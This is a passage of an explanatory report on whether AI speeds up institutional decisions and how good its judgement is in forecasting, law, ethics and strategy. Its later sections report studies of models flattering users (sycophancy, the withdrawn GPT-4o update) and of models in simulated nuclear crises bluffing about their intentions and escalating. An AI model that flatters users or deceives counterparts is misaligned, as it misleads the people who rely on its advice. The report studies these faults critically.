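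The best documented case is the NRC's safety review of a reactor that TerraPower wants to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In May 2024 the NRC expected the review to take 27 months. Thirteen months later it had cut the estimate to 19 months. In *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, a report for the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Finan (2025) attributes the change to the executive order and to a plan to run several reviews at the same time. Finan recommends that the NRC develop AI tools to give applications an early legal and technical review, which suggests that such tools played little part in the new schedule.

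The saving was real. The NRC had granted the permit by May 2026, within about two years of the first estimate, which had not included the commissioners' final review.

Some of the changes give the NRC less to examine. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports that the agency has proposed narrower environmental reviews and a change to a rule that protects people from radiation. A narrower review should finish sooner, but the time saved doesn't show that the NRC can do reviews of the same quality faster.

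The NRC has also finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from government demonstration reactors. The agency says it will still evaluate every project independently. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that senators are worried about skipped steps and that a commissioner complained the agency has lost its most experienced staff.

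The NRC is rewriting its regulations more slowly than the president wanted. His order gave the agency 18 months, until November 2026. In September, Nieh told Murphy that the work would continue well into 2027.

### From written code to finished software

Software companies record almost everything their developers do, so researchers can follow a gain from one stage of the work to the next. A developer usually submits changes as a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code.

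He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. They used company records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

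To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12 per cent came as soon as developers adopted the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more. The later gain is less certain, because developers who were getting more done for other reasons would also have used AI more.

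The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the extra code is not necessarily worth twice as much to customers, and the gain was small and statistically uncertain in the company's older code.

The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company let AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

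In absolute terms, people commented on more pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to 245.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is weak evidence against a sudden fall in quality, because lenient reviewers merge more and nobody reverses a bad change until someone notices the problem.

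Careful review also became slower, even as the company got more work done. Before AI use took off, nine in ten of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

The study stops at the merged pull request, and customers cannot use that until the company releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who used every kind of AI tool, including agents that work unsupervised, the gains shrank at each stage:

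| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

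Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The researchers' estimate is 0.25. In the simplest version of such a model, with AI output A, human work H and equal weights, a stage produces

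Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When A and H are both 1, Y is also 1. Doubling A raises Y to about 1.21, and even unlimited A raises it only to about 1.26. This resembles Amdahl's bound, except that the slow part limits how much people produce rather than how soon they finish. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, and the limit would change if AI took over more of the reviewing, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

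Both studies are observational, and software is unusually easy for AI to produce and test, so a regulator's results could be better or worse. Even so, counting the pages that AI tools draft would be as poor a way for a ministry to judge them as counting lines of code is for a software company.

### Why faster drafting can lengthen the wait

AI also makes it easier for people outside an institution to send it work. Suppose files reach an office at random, and its one reviewer can finish ten a day on average. In the standard model of such a queue, the average file spends 1/(10 − a) days in the office, where a is the average number that arrive each day. That time rises from half a day to two days when arrivals rise from eight a day to 9.5. The reviewer still has some spare time on average, but too little to catch up quickly after files arrive in clusters.

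An applicant might once have spent a day drafting a file and half a day waiting for the answer, or 1.5 days in all. The office's reviewer can finish ten files a day. AI cuts the applicant's drafting time to a tenth of a day, but if other applicants use it too and arrivals rise to 9.5 files a day, the whole process takes her 2.1 days. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two files every day, so after 250 working days it reaches 500 and a new file waits about 50 days. A small improvement in reviewing can help a lot when the office is near capacity. At 9.5 arrivals a day, a reviewer who could finish 11.5 files instead of ten would cut the wait for an answer back to half a day.

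AI could speed up nuclear licence applications but shift some of the work to the regulator. The US Department of Energy tested an AI tool called Gordian that turned technical material on a gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page document equivalent to part of a licence application. This took one day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, the tool sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range. If applicants submit such documents without correcting them, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will have to find the mistakes.

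Public consultations are easier to flood because anyone can respond. The millions of fabricated comments on net neutrality came before generative AI, and the campaigns on water reform needed only online forms and a template. AI lets one person write thousands of responses that all look different. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that the UK already has an AI tool for objecting to planning applications. An objector with a good case can now present it properly without a lawyer, but the planning office also has to consider weak objections.

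Peer review has a similar problem. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that some scientists were submitting more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and suspected that AI had made this possible. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher. The limit is easy to enforce and protects reviewers' time, but it turns away a researcher's seventh application even if it is excellent.

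Schmitz similarly suggests letting every citizen "say one thing" in a consultation. The government would then have to check who people are, which could discourage those who fear reprisals. It would also need an exception for organisations, since a water company or an environmental charity may have a hundred pages of relevant evidence.

Another remedy is for institutions to use AI to process the submissions they receive. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments, so that staff can compare their substance quickly and spot attempts to delay a bill. Consult does much the same for comments, and would probably process 100,000 responses in about four hours. But if officials then rank themes by how many responses mention them, whoever sends the most responses has the most influence. The water commission reduced this risk by stating where campaigns had greatly increased the number of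 responses to a question, and by separately considering responses that followed a single template.

### Changing the order of the work

The licensing reforms suggest that an institution can save a lot of time by reorganising its work. Legal, management and independent safety committee reviews have at times taken about a third of the NRC's schedule for a safety evaluation. The agency used to do them one after another. For the Kemmerer reactor, it planned to do them at the same time, while its staff were still finishing the safety report. This cut the last phase of the schedule from nine months to four, which accounts for most of the eight months saved.

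If those reviews had taken a third of the original 27 months, an AI system would have had to make them nine times faster to save the same eight months. The NRC saved that time mainly by changing the timetable. The executive order may deserve part of the credit, since the agency could have run the reviews in parallel years earlier but didn't.

The NRC has also changed its hearings. The law requires a hearing before the agency approves a major reactor project, even when nobody objects. Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory analysis which found that these hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months. The law does not specify their form. In 2023 the hearing for Hermes 1, a small test reactor, took about four months. The agency then decided to rely mainly on written documents, and the hearing for Hermes 2 took ten weeks. The second hearing may have been shorter partly because the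 commissioners had recently examined a similar project.

Larger savings may be possible if institutions reorganise their work as well as adopt AI. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) proposes a lighter way for the regulator and the applicant to exchange questions before any formal request for information. He projects savings of 65 per cent of review time and up to 77 per cent of labour, but notes that industry and government would first have to commit to the change.

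None of these cases directly compares an office that sped up its steps with one that reordered them. The nuclear figures show that reordering can save months, but nobody has measured what AI alone would have saved on the same applications. Reordering can also waste work, because if the safety committee finds a serious flaw while other staff are finishing their report, those staff may have to rewrite much of it.

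Skipping a legally required step can waste even more time. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to help draft the text that supports new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in Stokel-Walker's article that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency did not follow the required procedure. The agency would then have to start again, after saving a few weeks of drafting.

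AI can also save time by catching mistakes earlier. In Estonia, errors in gambling legislation let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax until a member of the public found them with a home-made AI tool. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills for errors. This would slow drafting slightly, but parliament would not have to pass a second law to correct a mistake it caught before the vote.

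## How good AI judgement is on forecasts, ethics, law and strategy

An institution gains little from deciding sooner with AI if the AI judges badly. If Wei Dai is right about feedback, AI should do best at forecasting and worse at ethics and strategy. Law should fall in between, because legal rules can show that an answer is wrong but often leave room for reasonable judges to disagree.

### Forecasting against the best people

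Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser tells the pesticide regulator that there is an 80 per cent chance that winter colony losses will be below 15 per cent. The adviser scores 0.2², or 0.04, if they are, and 0.8², or 0.64, if they aren't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

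ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly forecast much more accurately than others. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Epoch AI points out that developers cannot have trained their systems on ForecastBench's answers, because nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts.

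AI systems started well behind superforecasters at forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower scores are better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about a year of progress at the current rate, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

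AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15 per cent. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, particularly at 15 per cent, and the institute claims only parity.

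ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Many AI systems now probably beat superforecasters on these questions, which reward looking up a lot of data. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of future events, often ones with few precedents. Cassi's system now ranks slightly above the typical superforecaster on market questions too, the first AI system to do so. As recently as the spring, the best AI had scored about 0.059 on them and superforecasters about 0.039 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

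Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human baseline is a snapshot and not a live competitor. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions than the latest models did, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but top human forecasters already use AI for research, so that round may partly compare AI with people who are using AI.

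Another objection is that a system could do well on ForecastBench's market questions by simply repeating the current market price, which every forecaster is given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close.

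A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information the price lacks. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent, the market price implies 60 and a forecaster gives 90. The market is closer, but the forecaster is right that the price is too low. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) looks for this kind of information in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It concludes that leading models added almost nothing to the price and that larger models did no better. It also finds that superforecasters added far more in the only round with published human forecasts. A little-known group wrote the paper, nobody has reviewed it, and one round is very little evidence about human forecasters.

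Market prices may matter less to the regulator than to a trader, because no market covers winter colony losses. The regulator needs a system that forecasts well from statistics and published studies. AI does best on the dataset questions, which are closer to that task.

Live competitions against people avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that standard models answering a fixed prompt would overtake them by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May such models were only approaching the average of ordinary Metaculus users. The systems that do best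 in the cup, however, have extra software for research and for combining forecasts.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares tournament wins to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. Its author is a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. A year earlier, he thought AI could not compete with the best people on political questions. He changed his mind partly because judgement turned out to matter less than he had thought. People often rely on judgement when proper analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. He still finds that AI systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

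Betting is another test, since a trader profits by being right when the market is wrong. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, had gained 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But among many thousands of traders, a few will make very large profits by luck, and AI systems that lose money rarely get press coverage.

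### Forecasting what a decision would do

Most of these questions are about what will happen. The regulator also needs a conditional forecast of what would happen if it restricted the pesticide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind superforecasters.

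Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead the regulator. Suppose a parasitic mite is common in half of all years. In those years colonies lose 30 per cent of their bees without a ban on the pesticide and 27 per cent with one. In ordinary years they lose 15 per cent without a ban and 12 per cent with one. The ban cuts losses by three percentage points in both cases. But suppose public alarm makes the chance of a ban 80 per cent in a mite year, compared with 20 per cent in an ordinary year. The correct forecast of losses is then 24 per cent if there is a ban (0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 12) and 18 per cent if there isn't (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15). If the regulator took the difference between these forecasts as the effect of a ban, it would wrongly conclude that a ban raises losses by six percentage points.

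To find the effect of the ban, a forecaster has to compare years that differ only in whether the ban was in force. Holding ten yes-or-no factors constant gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do it cheaply, and at least one company tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to find out. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe the effect the AI was meant to predict. The regulator can't replay history this way, and the effect on bees is harder to simulate than a computer game.

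### Judges and the letter of the law

Answers to legal questions can be partly checked. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, an experiment previously run with 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Researchers varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it decide more like a judge, but none worked.

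In a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide a case about a fictitious car accident. They varied which state's court heard the case, where the accident happened and where the parties lived, which together determined which state's law applied. They also varied which side was more sympathetic, and found only weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. Posner and his collaborators have since repeated this experiment with newer models, including GPT-5. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the models applied the rules with complete consistency and without error, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

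Newer models followed the rules better than federal judges did on this case. Posner doubts that this makes them better judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. But some of those influences are improper, and a party who lost because the judge found the other side more likeable would have good reason to prefer the model.

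*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested the balance between rules and fairness more directly, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the rule against the circumstances of the case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Prompting them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people.

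Suppose a grower sprays the pesticide one day before a seasonal restriction ends, because a storm is about to make spraying impossible. An official might reduce the fine. A model that behaved as in these experiments would probably impose the full fine if told to apply the regulations, or none if told to be fair. The official who writes the prompt would therefore be making the most important judgement, perhaps without realising it. A regulator could ask the model for a compromise, but would have to specify how much weight to give the storm against the rule.

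Models also do worse when they have to produce a full legal judgment without carefully prepared materials. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average the models got 72 per cent of the facts right but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning. An examiner warned that one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model graded the answers and gave marks very different from those given by humans. This suggests that success with a short, self-contained American case may not carry over to a longer task in another country's law.

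### When people prefer a model's moral advice

Researchers have no answer key for most moral dilemmas, so they often ask people to rate the advice AI gives. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. However, the study used only ten pairs of answers, and university undergraduates wrote the human ones. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to GPT-4's style.

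*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in The New York Times' column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

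These ratings measure whether readers approve of the advice, which is useful for writing advice that people will accept, but they don't measure whether the advice is right. A panel from a society that accepted slavery would have given high marks to a well-written defence of it. Readers who have never faced a dilemma may also judge advice about it by whether it sounds careful and kind, and language models write fluently in that style. The same doubt applies to Appiah's reputation, since readers and editors also chose him because they liked his answers. But an ethicist has to defend his conclusions to other philosophers over many years, which is a harder test than a rating from strangers.

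Flattery makes ratings even less reliable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In further experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its users, became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

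Researchers can test moral advice without knowing the right answer by checking whether it is consistent. If a model says "no" when a regulator asks whether to ban a pesticide, it should say "yes" when asked whether to keep it on sale. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models from 2024 often failed this kind of test. The researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

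The models leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice, while people showed no such pattern. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Both faults persisted in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and when the researchers used everyday problems from an internet forum. A regulator that relied on such a model might leave a harmful pesticide on sale partly because the model is biased against actions such as a ban.

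Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developer had trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on results from psychology experiments. Developers train chatbots largely on people's ratings of their answers, so the biases probably came from the same kind of judgement that made GPT-4o look wiser than Appiah. This comparison is the best direct evidence for Wei Dai's worry about human graders, although it covers only one family of models.

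Some of the moral views that models appear to hold may also depend on how the question is formatted. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views no longer stood. A model can also match public opinion on average and still make errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and an older model predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated with the real ratings but clearly missed them in 52 of the 60 situations. They also tended to be too extreme about both good and bad acts.

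All the models named in these moral experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may be more consistent, because developers can easily generate pairs of equivalent questions and train a model to answer both the same way. But a consistent model could still judge badly, for example when weighing bees against farm income.

### Advice on business and war

Profit is an obvious measure of business strategy, but many things besides advice affect it. Researchers can isolate the effect of advice by giving an AI adviser to some firms at random. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023) reports a now old experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could consult GPT-4 through WhatsApp for five months, while the others received an ordinary business guide. On average, the AI adviser made no difference to revenue and profit.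 Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly lost roughly 8 to 10 per cent. The weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems.

Those losses bear on whether people or AI should make the judgements. Owners who were already successful may have been better at choosing which suggestions to follow, in which case the AI added to human judgement without replacing it. Or the model may have been too weak for the hard problems, which a newer one could handle. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and GPT-4's results may not apply to the models of 2026.

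In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can recognise a good strategy. They had several language models and human experts rank business models, 60 in each of two studies. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations from different models, prompts and assumed roles, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. That makes AI a plausible substitute for a panel of experts in sorting proposals. However, the researchers measured agreement with experts rather than later profit, so AI would have scored badly for spotting a good idea that the experts missed.

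Researchers cannot run trials in international crises, so they use simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries, and all five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. They showed little reluctance to use nuclear weapons, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Under pressure, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

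Leaders in 1962 did both. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The contrast is a reason to worry about letting AI handle a crisis, but it doesn't show that the same models would recommend nuclear war to a president. A model may treat the exercise as a game in which conceding means losing. It plays against other models, which may respond to threats differently from frightened people. The researcher also decides what the leaders know, what they may do and how their moves affect the result, so a small rule change could make compromise more attractive.

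A simulation can show how a model's choices change when the researcher changes one condition, such as a deadline. It could also reveal erratic behaviour before a government uses the system in a real crisis. But it can't show whether the system would handle a real crisis better than the people in charge. Even if a model acted peacefully in a thousand simulated crises, a government would still have to judge whether the simulated opponents behaved enough like real ones.

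### Agreement with the user and identical advice

Sycophancy is especially harmful in strategy because leaders often already favour a plan when they ask for advice. A minister who believes a rival will back down may describe the situation in a way that makes this seem likely, and an AI model may then supply reasons to believe it. The minister will feel better informed, although the advice contains little besides their own opinion.

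Users can reward this behaviour without intending to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The other general fault is that a model may give the same advice to everyone who asks. Katz and Zamir found that models' legal decisions varied far less than people's. This consistency is usually an advantage in law, since two people who commit the same offence should get the same fine, but it also means that a model's mistake can be repeated in every similar case.

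A board can make slightly worse decisions when all its members follow the same AI model, even if the model is a better judge than any one of them. Suppose each of nine members would vote for the better option 60 per cent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If they all follow a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the board is right only 70 per cent of the time. Real board members share some mistakes because they read the same newspapers and listen to one another, so the loss would be smaller and could be zero. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the board would clearly do better to follow it.

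Consulting several models should help if their mistakes differ, and models can disagree. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. In each case, someone had received a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other party for breaking the contract. Some lawyers think this is acceptable because a contract is an option to perform or pay. Others think a contract is a promise that a person ought to keep.

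When the prompt did not tell the model to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. Every model correctly calculated that breaking it became profitable at about $2,001. Their recommendations differed despite this shared result, which makes the case an unusually clear example of the difference between prediction and judgement.

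If a thousand businesses had asked GPT-5 whether to breach a contract, it would have advised all of them to do so, and most would not have known that another model would advise the opposite. Changing the prompt did not reliably fix this. When Rizner and his co-author told the models to act as the client's lawyer, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5 had already recommended it in 100 per cent of cases.

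Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, recommends checking important advice with several models. For a forecast, the user could average the answers, as Cassi's system does in a more elaborate way. But averaging GPT-5's and Claude's legal advice would produce a recommendation to break about half of all contracts, which neither school of lawyers would defend. Comparing the models' answers would mainly help the client see that there is a question to decide.

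### Does quality fall as feedback thins?

The broad pattern fits the sceptics' prediction. AI matches the best people on ordinary forecasts, does worse on conditional ones, applies legal rules accurately but balances them poorly against fairness, and has given inconsistent moral advice. But the comparison is imperfect, because most of the moral evidence comes from 2024 models and the forecasting evidence from 2026 models. Improvement is also harder to detect where there is no agreed answer, so AI's ethical judgement could have improved a lot without anyone being able to prove it.

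Two findings count against the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute had expected market questions, which often concern unusual events, to be harder for AI than questions about data. AI caught up on market questions in July, only about two months after it did on data questions. *Telling the Future* also concludes that much human judgement is a shortcut for research. If that is true in other fields, AI could do well by researching questions even where nobody trained it with clear feedback.

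Forecasts of AI progress are a good test of AI judgement because they can eventually be checked and the past is a poor guide to them. Astral Codex Ten notes that both superforecasters and AI systems have underestimated the speed of AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving within the year one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may fail when progress is accelerating. They may also have made one large mistake that affected every question, because advances in AI tend to come together.

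Telling an AI system to assume faster progress doesn't solve the problem because, according to experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what faster progress would imply. This seems to be the weakness sceptics expected, but human experts have made the same error on the same questions, and AI may have learned it from them.

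There is even less evidence on long-range forecasts. Researchers will not wait 50 years for a result, and Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of forecasts over as long as 25 years, which tested people. Researchers could extend Forethought's idea of testing AI on past events by using models trained only on much older texts, which would let them check thousands of long-range forecasts at once. Such a test could show whether a model that forecasts next month well also forecasts well decades ahead, but not which of the futures it predicted was worth choosing.

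## Whether people can check AI advice faster than they could decide

AI advice that is usually right is most useful to people who can spot when it is wrong. Plans for keeping people in charge of AI usually rely on a person to do this by checking the AI's recommendations before accepting or rejecting them. Checking has to be faster than deciding from scratch, or the AI saves no time, and it has to catch enough of the errors.

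### Human time as the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check is replacing intelligence as the limit on economic growth. In their model, AI can take over any task whose results someone can measure, however much training people need to do it. The cost of automating these tasks falls as computing power and knowledge grow, but checking the results still takes human time. They write the cost of verifying a task as

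w × t / S,

where w is what an expert checker earns, t is the time before events reveal whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often anticipate how a piece of work will turn out. But their pay may rise faster than their experience. If someone with four times a colleague's experience earns eight times as much, each of that person's checks costs twice as much.

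An organisation can safely automate a task if AI costs less than a person and checking its work costs less than the organisation is willing to spend. Suppose a company has ten tasks, and AI can do eight of them more cheaply than staff can. The company can afford to check five tasks, including four of those eight, so it can safely automate those four. The other four of the eight are too expensive to check, but competition may push the company to automate them anyway. Catalini and colleagues expect such tasks to multiply, filling the economy with output that scores well on every measure but isn't what anyone wanted.

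Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treated human judgement as a scarce complement to plentiful machine prediction. Catalini and colleagues think machines will also learn much of that judgement from the data experts leave behind whenever they exercise it. They expect the need for checking to outlast the need for human judgement.

The model is theoretical, and its formula makes slow feedback look like a problem only for checking, although slow feedback hides the errors of people who decide for themselves just as well. The paper's distinction between easy and "shaky" verification is more useful. A mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how an AI system found it, but chemists could make thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, before anyone could establish its long-term effects. The regulator's work includes both kinds of verification. Staff can quickly compare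 a residue figure with the test it came from, but they can't quickly confirm that growers will not switch to a worse chemical.

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people able to check AI's work. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, which AI is taking over, and experts who correct AI systems produce the data that will train their replacements. So far there is little field evidence that people are losing skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people work with AI, including a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the rate at which they found precancerous growths when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect the rate, and some other measures of performance did not significantly decline.

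### Judgement that looks competent

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, answers Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb more directly. Lovén argues that a model that ranks job applicants or writes a peer review is producing "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost, rather than a prediction for someone else to judge. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgement, so Lovén thinks AI now competes with them for that role.

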